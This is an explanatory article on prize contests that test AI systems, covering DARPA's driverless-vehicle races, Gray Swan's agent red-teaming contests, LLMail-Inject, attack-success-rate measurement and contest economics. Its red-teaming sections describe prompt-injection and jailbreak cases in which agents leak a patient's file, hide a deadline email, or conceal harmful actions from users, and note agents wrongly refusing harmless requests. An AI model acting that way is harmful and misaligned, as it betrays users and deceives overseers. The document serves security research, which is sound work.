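# Prize contests for finding robustness and security failures in AI systems

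## What a robustness or security contest is and how it is built

In a robustness or security contest, an organiser sets a hard test for AI systems, and outsiders compete, nearly always for prize money, either to pass the test or to make a system fail. Government agencies, software companies and AI developers have paid for these contests, which have covered systems ranging from driverless trucks to office assistants that can send email.

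In March 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for the driverless vehicle that crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, in under ten hours. Nobody won the prize. A pickup truck from the team Digital Auto Drive travelled six miles, then paused to let a recovery vehicle pass. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), it could not get going again because of a rock the size of a football. Bruce Hall, a member of the team, told Scientific American that the truck was not programmed to accelerate hard in that situation.

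In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a contest against AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. One agent played a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 invented patients, and had written instructions never to look up anyone except the current user. A contestant persuaded it to fetch another patient's file and disclose its contents. The exchange appears in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin and colleagues.

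### Who enters, and what kind of failure turns up

DARPA's desert race was a build contest, in which entrants submit a system that must pass the organiser's test. Gray Swan's was an attack contest, in which the organiser pays entrants to make someone else's system fail. Builders hope to avoid failures, so the record of what went wrong in the desert was a by-product that DARPA had to compile itself. Attackers look for failures and usually find far more of them, though their findings are poor evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

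Failures also differ in their cause. A robustness failure happens under unusual or difficult conditions that nobody arranged to defeat the system, while a security failure happens because someone deliberately tried to cause it.

Either kind of contest, build or attack, can test either robustness or security. In 2021 Twitter invited outsiders to look for bias in the model that chose how to crop pictures on its site. Entrants got the code, and the company paid out $7,000 in prizes, as Tech Brew (2021) reported. The winning entry showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. This was an attack contest, but it found a robustness failure, because the model would have treated an ordinary user's photograph the same way. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes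 a 2024 competition that accepted defences as well as attacks. A defence had to stop a language model from leaking a secret string while other entrants tried to extract it, so entrants who wrote defences were in a build contest that tested security.

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or evaluator to find its weaknesses, and a contest is one way to recruit people to do it. A contest differs from a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay for each qualifying flaw that someone reports, although some contests are in effect bug bounties with a closing date.

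### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the attack success rate

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malicious code. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a set, which makes it much more valuable to an attacker.

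Prompt injection instead exploits the fact that a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any document it has fetched as text, and cannot reliably tell which text carries authority. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the overriding instructions into the conversation, as with the medical clerk. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to redirect what the agent does. The user is then the victim and may never notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks an inbox for urgent messages. A planted marketing email gets it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

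Organisers mostly report results as an attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts, but they count attempts in different ways. Dziemian and colleagues analysed the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 against 13 models. They recorded 8,648 successes. Entrants held 271,588 chats with the models and asked for a verdict on 67,634 of them, so the success rate is 3.2% of all chats, as published, or 12.8% of the chats submitted for a verdict. In the contest with the medical clerk, about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is roughly 3.4%, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a headline figure of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions. Anyone who compared that 12.7% with the later contest's 3.2% would see a large improvement that came only from the different denominators.

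The number of tries allowed matters even more. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and 392 tries, that is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and identifies a published comparison with the same problem. One jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first method got credit if the best-looking of 392 responses to a request passed, while the other had only one response per request. The paper likens this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

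Scenario coverage, the share of test scenarios in which entrants broke a system at least once, is a useful companion to attack success rate, which reflects how hard attackers had to work. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that held up best in the Arena, had an attack success rate of 0.5%, but entrants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

### What the organiser has to decide

The organiser of every contest decides seven things, sometimes without much thought: the target, the entrants' access and knowledge, what counts as success, who judges, what to pay for, how the rounds run, and what is released afterwards. A bad decision on any of these can hide a real failure or produce a false one.

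A target system can look secure because it is incompetent. LLMail-Inject was an attack contest, run mostly by researchers at Microsoft, against an imitation email assistant. One of its defences reformatted incoming emails so that the model could tell them apart from instructions. When the smaller of the two models, Phi-3, had a long batch of emails to read, almost no attack got past this defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect the model could not process the formatting, which would also have kept it from following malicious instructions. A target's configuration can also make it look less secure than it is in normal use. The Arena's organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models to keep the comparison fair. When they later replayed a fixed set of attacks on one model, Kimi K2, 35% succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it. Some of the failures found in such a contest may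 therefore come from a version that few customers use.

Contests also vary widely in how much access and knowledge they give entrants, two of the criteria the US standards agency NIST uses to classify attacks, according to the OECD's summary of its taxonomy. LLMail-Inject told entrants which defences they faced so that they could mount adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to a particular defence. Otherwise, a defence may pass only because nobody has studied it. The Arena went further and showed entrants the whole preceding conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers would rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound. That bound covers only single-turn attacks, and an attacker who could watch the agent's reply and try again in the same conversation might do better.

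Contest rules can also restrict tools. The official rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the 2025 contest with the medical clerk, required entrants to write every attack by hand. This is fair to entrants but can leave failures undiscovered. OpenAI later used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the Arena. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Human red teamers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

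Even in a race, the length of the test determines what counts as success. Before its desert race, DARPA held a qualifying round on a 1.4-mile course at a California speedway, and eight of the 21 teams that came completed it. No vehicle finished the desert course or even got past mile 7.4.

For language systems, the criterion is usually written. In roughly four out of five scenarios, the Arena required an attack both to trigger the harmful action and to keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Concealment is worth studying, but this requirement excludes harmful actions that the reply reveals, which some readers would care about. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases also passed the check on the reply, so its published rate was 8.5%. Loose criteria can instead count too many responses as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues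 reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found that they included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activity, they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, so a model that answers the other nine has not obviously failed.

With tens of thousands of submissions, it is mostly software that applies the criterion. In the 2025 agent contest, AI judges gave instant verdicts, and entrants could appeal to human experts from the British and American government AI institutes. Automated judges make mistakes, which are damaging when they affect some systems differently from others. Suppose the true success rate against a system is *α*. If a judge recognises a share *T* of real successes and wrongly passes a share *F* of failed attacks, the reported success rate will be, on average, *Tα* + *F*(1 − *α*). Chouldechova and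 colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, with *α* at 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge leans more towards false alarms on the first system than on the second, the reported rates could be 60% and 46%, making the second look clearly safer. In a real case, researchers testing Claude 2.1 noticed that their judges often mistook one of its safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

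What a contest pays for affects what entrants look for, and a flat price per success tends to attract copies of the same attack. In 2025 Gray Swan counted each entrant's break of a given model on a given behaviour only once. It also set aside $10,000 for harmless requests that agents wrongly refused, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would have looked perfect. An experiment with automated attackers, described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), shows that a large number of successes can mean little. One tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. Researchers retrained the model separately on each collection. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other version in 11. The researchers think the larger collection was mostly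 the same few tricks reworded. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

Staging is the order in which people, targets and defences enter a contest. The 2025 contest released new behaviours and models in weekly waves. OpenAI's o3 arrived late, which may have inflated its rate, presumably because contestants had already practised for weeks. LLMail-Inject ran a second phase with stronger defences, and nobody broke GPT-4o-mini, the better of its two models, when all the defences were on. That is encouraging, but the organisers had changed the text classifier, the judge's instructions, the system instructions and several other things at once, and they say they cannot tell which change was responsible. Some organisers also use an early round as a filter. Microsoft (2025) opened the research stage of its Zero Day Quest to everyone from August to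 October 2025 and let researchers qualify for an invitation-only event at its headquarters the following spring.

Finally, contests differ in how many attacks they publish. The LLMail-Inject organisers released all 208,095 distinct attack prompts. Gray Swan's Arena published only 95 attacks, all of which had beaten an open model but no closed one; each sponsoring developer received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Withholding attacks limits misuse and also keeps them useful as tests, because developers can train against published attacks, and passing them later then proves little. Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, let through fewer than 5% of attacks on older fixed tests but 32% of the LLMail-Inject attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*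 gives as the main reason for running contests that real adversaries keep adapting while fixed tests stay the same. But if outsiders cannot read the winning attacks, they cannot detect when a judge has passed bad ones or measure transfer, which is how well an attack found on one model works on another.

### From prototype to live product

Deployment is better treated as a scale, because a failure found at one point on it may not occur at the next. Organisers tend to describe their targets simply as deployed or realistic.

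The prototype is at the near end. The 2004 vehicles were one-off machines that no customer had ever used, and DARPA learned from their breakdowns about the state of the technology rather than about any product. A simulated copy of a product comes next, as in LLMail-Inject. The inbox, the user and the emails were all synthetic, but the pieces resembled those of a real assistant and included one classifier that Microsoft uses in production. A copy lets the organiser vary one component at a time, which is hard to do with something customers depend on.

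Some contests use a target closer to a real product: the production model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where nothing the model does has outside effects. In the 2025 agent contest, 22 models from the leading developers, a few of them unreleased, worked with simulated tools. The clerk's disclosure showed that the model would make the forbidden request to the database, but not whether a hospital's own access controls would have refused it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later three-week Gray Swan contest that is a step closer to real products, in which entrants attack production agent harnesses, the software that connects models to their tools.

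Some contests let participants attack a live product. In February and March 2026, Microsoft offered Zero Day Quest participants between $250 and $30,000 per qualifying finding in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software. The event also had other targets. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* reports that, over the whole event, the company paid $2.3 million across 700 submissions and learned of about 80 high-impact flaws in its cloud and AI services. Many of these flaws involved weaknesses in identity checks or in the barriers that separate customers' data. A sandbox containing only a model and simulated tools lacks these protections, so participants couldn't find such flaws there.

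## What the economics of prizes predicts

Economists studied prize contests long before anyone offered prizes for breaking language models. Most of their work concerns how many people the organiser should admit and how to pay them. In theory, admitting more people has opposing effects. Each additional entrant gives the contest another chance of success but also increases competition, and people who expect to lose tend to work less or stay away.

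### The case for a small field and the case for a large one

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled a sponsor who wants an innovation but cannot write a sensible contract for it, because the sponsor cannot see how hard researchers work and a court cannot verify what they produce. In a tournament, the sponsor names a prize in advance and pays it to whoever does best. Each researcher in the model works less as more researchers enter, so the sponsor does better by limiting the number of entrants.

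In some later models, the best number of contestants is only two, since one rival is enough to keep a person working. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argued that this was bad advice for many innovation contests, among which they count DARPA's race for driverless vehicles. A sales manager who runs a contest wants good results from the whole staff, while a research department will accept a hundred bad ideas to get one outstanding one. Having more contestants makes an outstanding idea more likely.

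The version of their model closest to flaw hunting is what they call a trial-and-error project. Entrants cannot tell how good an idea is until they test it, each test costs money, and the best result wins the whole prize. With a prize *A*, *n* entrants and a cost *c* per test, each entrant runs *A*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*) tests. As *n* rises, each entrant runs fewer tests, but the total, *A*(*n* − 1)/(*nc*), grows.

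Suppose the prize is $20,000 and a test costs $10. Two entrants run 500 tests each, 1,000 in all. Fifty run about 39 each, or 1,960 in all, and 400 run about five each, or 1,995. The total can never pass 2,000, because 2,000 tests cost as much as the prize. Free entry therefore never hurts this sponsor, though entrants after the first few dozen add very few tests. It also leaves entrants with almost nothing after they pay for testing. Each can expect to clear $8 if 50 people enter, and about 12 cents if 400 do. If learning how the target works also takes $50 worth of each entrant's time, the model supports only 20 entrants.

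Attack contests differ from this model in two ways. Entrants in the model learn nothing from a failed test, while people attacking a language model learn a good deal from how it refuses. The sponsor in the model wants the single best solution, but the organiser of an attack contest usually wants many different flaws. Terwiesch and Xu find that free entry is no longer optimal when the sponsor cares about the average submission instead of the best. An attack contest probably falls between these two cases, since a new kind of attack is worth a lot and a tenth copy of a known one is worth very little.

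*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an error in the 2008 theory and shows that not everyone slackens as the field grows. Some highly expert entrants may work harder, because the best of their rivals is likely to be better in a bigger field. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found this pattern among 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

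### A test on 9,661 programming contests

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects at once with data from TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests. TopCoder divided the entrants to each event, typically several hundred people, into virtual rooms of at most 20. Every room in a division got the same three problems and 75 minutes, and people were ranked within their room. Room sizes varied for reasons unrelated to the problems, because some registrants never appeared and the entrants did not divide evenly into rooms of 20. The researchers could therefore compare a room of 16 with a room of 19 working on the same problem, after adjusting for each person's skill rating. Their data covered 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem pairings from 2001 to 2007.

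Each extra competitor lowered a room's average score by 4.63 points. The mean was about 283, so going from 15 people to 20 lowered it by roughly 8%. The room's top score fell by only 0.88 points per extra competitor, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. For the top score, the benefit of extra attempts nearly offset the discouragement from added competition.

The effect of added rivals on the top score depended on the problem. TopCoder's designers label each problem with the areas of knowledge it draws on, and about half draw on only one. Each added rival lowered the top score by 5.46 points on single-area problems but raised it by about 2.2 on mixed ones, where nobody knew in advance which approach would work. In a typical single-area problem, contestants had to calculate how many overlapping playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length out from a table edge,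 and 82% of the 264 submissions were right. A mixed problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

If this carries over to attack contests, a large open field is most useful against a hard target for which no standard trick works, while a weak target needs only a few competent people. Whether it carries over is very uncertain. Nearly all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, which is weak evidence about the difference between 50 entrants and 400, and the effort involved was 75 minutes of concentration rather than a month of weekends. The drop in average scores was also just as large in contests with no cash prize, so expected winnings cannot be the whole explanation, and people seem to care about where they place.

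### Fifty entrants or 400

A simpler example ignores effort. Suppose each of *n* entrants independently has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, and those who find it split a $20,000 prize. The chance that at least one entrant finds it is 1 − 0.99^*n*, the same formula that applies to repeated tries by one attacker. Each entrant's expected winnings are $20,000 times that chance, divided by *n*.

Increasing the number of entrants from 50 to 400 raises the chance that someone finds a failure from about 39% to about 98%, but cuts each entrant's expected winnings from $158 to $49. The organiser would clearly prefer 400 entrants. The larger group would lose its advantage only if each entrant's chance of finding a failure fell from 1% to about 0.13%.

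But the organiser may not get 400 entrants. If taking part costs a typical person $100 worth of time, people will stop entering at about 160, when each person's expected winnings have fallen to $100. The chance that someone finds a failure will then be 80%. To make entry worthwhile for 400 such people, the organiser would have to raise the prize to about $41,000.

All of this assumes that entrants are independent, which they rarely are, because they read the same write-ups and try the same tricks. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the target is open to a familiar trick, which each entrant then has a 10% chance of trying, and a 90% chance that nothing the entrants know will work. Each entrant's chance of success is still 1%, but the chance that anyone succeeds is 9.9% with 50 entrants and 10% with 400. The extra 350 entrants barely raise the chance of a success, but they cut each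 entrant's expected winnings from $40 to $5.

When entrants share tricks, a contest that nobody wins is also much weaker evidence that the system is hard to break. If 400 independent entrants all fail, the organiser can be fairly confident that each person's chance of success is below 1%, because at 1% all 400 would fail only one time in 50. In the example with shared tricks, they all fail nine times in ten.

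Dependence can also work in the organiser's favour. If 50 entrants agreed to search 50 different hundredths of the possibilities, the chance of a find would be 50% instead of 39%, and 100 entrants would be certain to succeed. Prize money gives them little reason to coordinate, but an organiser can get some of the same benefit by recruiting different kinds of people. Terwiesch and Xu cite a study of 166 scientific problems posted on InnoCentive, a company that runs contests for industrial clients, which found that problems were more likely to be solved when they attracted specialists from varied fields.

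### Reading security from a price

In 2002 software buyers had no good way to tell a secure product from an insecure one, so makers had little reason to invest in security. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring security by the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could discover and exploit a flaw.

A firm can pay for evidence of both an upper and a lower bound on the cost to break a product. For the upper bound, someone offers a reward for the first working flaw. If a finder sells one for $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought it for the same price. For the lower bound, the maker pays a fixed reward for every distinct flaw, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. The maker then claims that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward.

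A generous fixed reward overpays for easy flaws, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward until someone claims it. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, describes the scheme in full and identifies it as an auction in which the price rises until a seller accepts. After each valid report, the reward returns to its minimum and starts rising again, and only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Ozment's hypothetical company starts at $250, receives no reports for 32 days, and tells the trade press that the unclaimed reward has reached $1,018. In *How to Buy Better Testing*, Schechter treats the price that emerges from such a market as the measure of quality.

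The upper bound is well supported because someone sold a working flaw at that price, and it holds until the maker repairs the flaw. The lower bound is inferred from nobody coming forward, and that inference depends on several premises that often fail.

The first premise is that enough capable people are looking. Schechter assumes that anyone who thinks they can find a flaw for less than the reward will do so. But they have to hear of the offer, spend time learning the product, and accept that they will earn nothing if they fail. Ozment notes that the maker does not know how many people are searching. If only three people have tried for a $20,000 reward, it may go unclaimed even when the system is very weak.

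Schechter's argument also assumes that finders will sell to the maker rather than to someone else. Suppose a flaw costs $5,000 to find, the maker offers $20,000, and an outside buyer pays $50,000. The maker receives no report and advertises a cost to break of at least $20,000, which is four times too high. Schechter replied that outside buyers would not pay much, because either party to a secret sale could also sell the flaw to the maker, who would then repair it. Ozment thinks this dismisses the problem too quickly. A flaw stays useful between the report and the repair, so a finder can collect the reward and also sell the flaw to someone else for use during those few days or weeks. Ozment proposes that the maker withhold part of the reward if attacks appear before the repair, but that deters only finders whose outside offer is smaller than the amount withheld. Some finders will also use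 the flaw themselves.

Some finders stay silent and wait for a higher reward. Schechter relies on competition to make them report, since a rival may report the same flaw first. In Ozment's hypothetical example, the reward rises by $24 a day. At $250, waiting another day pays as long as the chance of a rival reporting the same flaw that day is below about 9%. At $1,018, the threshold is about 2%. Finders will therefore report obvious flaws quickly and hold back obscure ones. If flaws turn up more or less at random, so that two people seldom find the same one, waiting carries little risk. Overlap between entrants makes a large crowd less useful, but here it helps the organiser by making waiting riskier. Finders can also agree among themselves to hold out, and Ozment's main defence against that is to keep the number of participants secret. Others may keep quiet because they fear retaliation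 from the maker, which is one reason the scheme uses a trusted third party and lets people report anonymously.

Even an accurate price may be a poor guide to how much a system can safely protect. Schechter's example is a system that costs $1,000 to break and protects $100, which is safe only if the attacker cannot use the same break ten times. Plenty of software allows that kind of reuse, and a universal jailbreak of a widely used model would work far more than ten times.

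The scheme is also expensive to run honestly. A maker that advertises a $20,000 assurance has to pay $20,000 for each new flaw, and reports tend to surge after release, when customers use the product in ways no tester thought of. The maker also pays for reports it used to get free. It may be tempted to reject valid reports as duplicates, or to have an accomplice "find" a planted flaw to reset a large reward. Ozment proposes that the third party judge the reports and hold the money in escrow.

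Ozment considers the reward most useful for comparing one product with another. This is more defensible than treating it as an absolute measure, but the comparison still requires the products to attract similar numbers of searchers and similar outside offers. A popular product will usually attract more of both. Developers also keep updating AI models, and a reward that went unclaimed on last month's version is not evidence about this month's.

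### What each payment rule rewards

Schechter's scheme combines a payment for the first find with a payment for every find, and the two affect people's behavior quite differently.

Paying only for the first find rewards speed. Entrants start with whatever they already know and keep their progress secret, and the search ends when somebody claims the money. This suits an organiser with a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone can break the system, but it is a poor way to learn how many flaws there are. In the example with 400 independent entrants, about four people on average would find the flaw, and all but the fastest would get nothing. Each entrant's expected winnings are still $49, but they are much riskier than under a shared prize, which matters to entrants who depend on the income.

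A flat price for every find removes the rivalry. At $20,000 per successful entrant, each person's expected winnings are $200 however many others take part, so a larger field doesn't discourage anyone. But the organiser's expected bill grows from $10,000 with 50 entrants to $80,000 with 400, and much of that money goes to repeat finds of the same flaw. Most organisers respond by paying only for distinct finds, which restores some of the rivalry and requires someone to decide what counts as distinct. Gray Swan's 2025 rule against counting repeat breaks did not stop entrants from using one trick on many models.

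A prize for the shortest successful attack gives entrants a reason to keep working after their first success. They trim a working attack and see what still succeeds, so the organiser gets compact examples that show which parts matter. But entrants have no reason to develop attacks that need a long story or many turns of conversation, so the absence of such attacks from the results is not evidence about whether they work. Once a short attack becomes known, entrants are likely to trim it further instead of looking for a different one.

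Paying by rank rewards contestants for beating each other on whatever measure the organiser chooses. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that for workers who do not mind risk, pay based on rank can produce the same efficient effort as pay based on output. Paying by rank also gives the organiser a fixed budget. But someone in 60th place with a week to go has little reason to continue, and someone near the top may hold back a good attack so that rivals cannot learn from it.

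The best way to split prize money across ranks depends on how luck affects the results. In Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error case, giving everything to the winner draws out the most effort. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) find that this holds when luck varies moderately, but that spreading the money over more ranks draws out more effort when extreme luck is common. Finding a new attack on a well-defended model looks more like the second case, though nobody seems to have measured it.

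An organiser can also tie prizes to what happens during the contest. Lemus and Marshall (2025), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, compared this with the usual practice of awarding the whole pool on final rankings. Their statistical model and randomised trial both indicate that making prizes depend on the contest's history can significantly improve the outcome. An attack contest could pay extra for the first break of an AI model that has withstood two weeks of attacks, to keep entrants from going back to easier models.

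### Leaderboards and hunters who move on

Most online contests show entrants a live ranking. In theory this could help or hurt. A strong leader may drive others away, but entrants who can't see their rivals may stop too early because they don't know how much more work they need to do. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied 57 large contests on Kaggle, where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. All 57 had a leaderboard, so they fitted a model of how teams decide whether to submit again or quit, and used it to estimate what would have happened without one. They found that leaderboards increased submissions by 21% on average, mostly from the stronger teams, and raised the top score by 1.7%.

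Because those figures depend on the model, the pair also ran an experiment with 44 contests for students at the University of Illinois, a random half of which had a leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard again drew more submissions and produced higher top scores. In the Kaggle analysis, leaderboards helped more where a submission was costly relative to the prize, and where strong teams' scores varied widely, so that the lead changed often.

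This is good evidence that leaderboards get people to do more, but weaker evidence that they would uncover more kinds of flaw. Kaggle's teams were all trying to improve the same number, while an attacker chasing points may repeat a reliable trick on the next model. Kaggle also calculated live scores from one part of its test data and the final ranking from another part, whose scores were hidden from entrants. An attack contest that pays on instant verdicts has no such protection, so entrants can tune their attacks to the judge's mistakes. Organisers have some choice over how much to show and when. *Designing Dynamic Contests* finds that this choice affects both the chance of success and the time it takes, and that intermediate awards can be a useful way to show entrants how the competition stands.

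Contests also compete with one another for hunters. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2016) examined 35 bug bounty programmes that companies ran through the website HackerOne. The rate of discoveries in a programme fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, the tenth week brings about 40% as many discoveries as the first, and the hundredth about 16%. Each hunter found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme, so managers who wanted to find more flaws needed more hunters. When a new programme opened, reports to the older ones fell, because hunters left for the new one, where the easy flaws were still available.

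These departures also weaken an unclaimed reward as evidence of security. Reports can decline because a programme's flaws are running out or because its hunters have gone elsewhere. The organiser can't tell which from the number of reports alone, and would need to know how many people are still searching, and for how long.

Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses proposals to keep hunters from leaving. A programme could pay more for each new valid report, admit only invited hunters, or give talented researchers a grant whether or not they find anything. Raising the payment makes some sense, since each new flaw tends to be harder to find than the last. The other two proposals, as Trail of Bits remarks, come close to hiring a consulting firm to audit the code. Newcomers also need a reputation to be invited but have nowhere to earn one. A grant solves the entrant's problem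 in the example with 400 people, because it pays for the search itself, but the organiser has to judge in advance who is worth paying.

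## Field trials of driverless vehicles and humanoid robots

Field trials of driverless vehicles have room for fewer entrants than online contests. DARPA received 106 applications for its March 2004 desert race but capped the field at 20 vehicles so that all of them could start and finish in daylight. It therefore tested entrants on short courses before the long one, and its later contests worked in much the same way. Each stage eliminated some machines but let through others whose faults appeared only on a longer or rougher course.

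### The desert race of 2004

Eighty-six teams sent in a technical paper by the deadline, and DARPA judged 45 of the designs to be of military interest. Many of those vehicles looked unlikely to be ready in time. The agency picked 19 teams based on their papers and added six more after site visits.

Twenty-one of the 25 teams came to the California Speedway in the week before the race. Officials inspected the vehicles, tested their emergency stops and sent them round a 1.4-mile course with fixed and moving obstacles. Eight vehicles completed the course, nine got part of the way, two never left the starting area and two withdrew. DARPA then named 15 finalists, so at least seven had never finished the short course. According to the Red Team's own account, *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004), only that team, from Carnegie Mellon University, qualified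 under the rules as first published. The trials gave officials some assurance that they could stop a runaway vehicle, but much less that the vehicles could drive across a desert.

Two of the 15 vehicles withdrew on race day, and four more failed in the starting area. One had locked brakes, one circled the wrong way and two ran into walls. Three others stopped within the first mile. One flipped over at its first right-angle turn, one got tangled in wire, and one left the route and sat for 90 minutes while its sensors failed to find the way back. The other six travelled more than a mile.

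| Vehicle or team | Miles | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandstorm (Red Team) | 7.4 | Left the road at a hairpin bend and got stuck on an earth bank |
| SciAutonics II | 6.7 | Ran into an embankment on a mountain climb |
| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | Could not get past a rock after a pause |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | Stopped on a steep hill with too little throttle |
| Team Caltech | 1.3 | Went through a fence and could not get back through it |
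| TerraMax | 1.2 | Backed away from roadside bushes several times, then could not go on |

These distances are DARPA's, though some accounts give Sandstorm's as 7.32 miles.

Urmson and colleagues traced the run of Sandstorm, a converted Humvee, almost minute by minute. About three hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a disc with 2,586 points marking the route. Fourteen people at Carnegie Mellon's workstations used maps and aerial photographs to turn these points into a precise path. On the road, the truck's software could shift this path only within limits to avoid obstacles.

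In the first 11 minutes, Sandstorm hit three fence posts. Its sensors detected them, but the software plotted the swerve in the wrong place and reacted too weakly. The designers had assumed that desert trails have banks or rough ground along their edges. Their shortcut worked well enough for such continuous edges but failed for a single post, a weakness the team already knew about. The third post was reinforced, and the truck pushed against it for almost two minutes before knocking it over.

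Twelve minutes later the truck hit a boulder. The planned path ran about a metre left of the middle of the road, and the software kept the truck within a corridor that narrowed to a metre wide. The sensors had detected the boulder, and the truck would have avoided it if the software had allowed it to leave the corridor.

The run ended two minutes later at a hairpin. A sharp angle in the planned path triggered a filter that discarded the laser readings, which were still usable, so the truck followed satellite positioning alone. The positioning was slightly off, the path consisted of straight segments instead of a curve, and the steering software tended to cut corners. These three errors, which Urmson and colleagues think contributed about equally, put the truck 1.5 to 2 metres left of the road's centre, and its left wheels slid off the edge.

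A better speedway course might have exposed the fence-post problem. A short course seems much less likely to have caught the hairpin failure, which resulted from a combination of a mountain road, a hand-edited map and a position error, none of which would have stopped the truck on its own.

### More filters for the 2005 race

DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million for a second race on October 8, 2005, and put far more work into choosing the entrants. It described the selection process in a report to Congress (DARPA, 2006).

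| Stage | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 106 | 195 |
| First screening | 86 technical papers | 136 videos |
| Site visits | Used to fill the last six places | 118 teams |
| Invited to the speedway | 25, of which 21 came | 43 |
| Qualifying course | 1.4 miles | 2.5 miles, at least three tries |
| Completed it at least once | 8 | 23 |
| Finalists | 15 | 23 |
| Finished the desert course | 0 | 5 |

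This time each team first had to send a five-minute video of its vehicle in operation, because a technical paper can describe a vehicle that does not exist. Two officials then spent two and a half hours with each of 118 teams and watched the vehicle make three runs over about 200 metres of turns and obstacles. The runs were enough to identify vehicles that could not stay within bounds or avoid obstacles. Forty teams advanced to the semi-finals. Nine others got more time and a second evaluation in August, and three of them also advanced.

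The new speedway course had a narrow gate, a steep hill, another vehicle to get past, and a 100-foot tunnel that cut off satellite signals. The tunnel tested for dependence on satellite positioning, which had caused Sandstorm to fail. The first vehicle to try the course completed it, and five teams finished all three of their runs.

DARPA reported that scores from the videos, the site visits and the speedway all correlated with performance in the desert, and took this as validation of its methods. The correlation shows that DARPA ranked its finalists sensibly. It is weaker evidence that the cut-off was right, because DARPA never ran the rejected vehicles in the desert and cannot know how many would have done well. There were exceptions even among the finalists. Gray Team, a first-time entrant, finished the race after completing only one of its speedway runs. Axion Racing stopped halfway through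 the desert, although it had completed every speedway run.

The race covered 132 miles, again with a limit of ten hours. DARPA gave teams the exact route two hours before their start and had kept them out of the area since July so that nobody could rehearse. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. The Red Team's other vehicle came third and Gray Team fourth, both well inside the limit.

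The fifth finisher was TerraMax, the truck that bushes had stopped in 2004. At sunset it was about 80 miles along the route, and officials paused it for the safety of the crew following it. They thought it could still finish within ten hours of driving, so they left it on the course overnight with its engine running and let it continue at sunrise. It averaged 10.2 mph and took almost 13 hours, so only four of the five finishers met the organiser's ten-hour limit.

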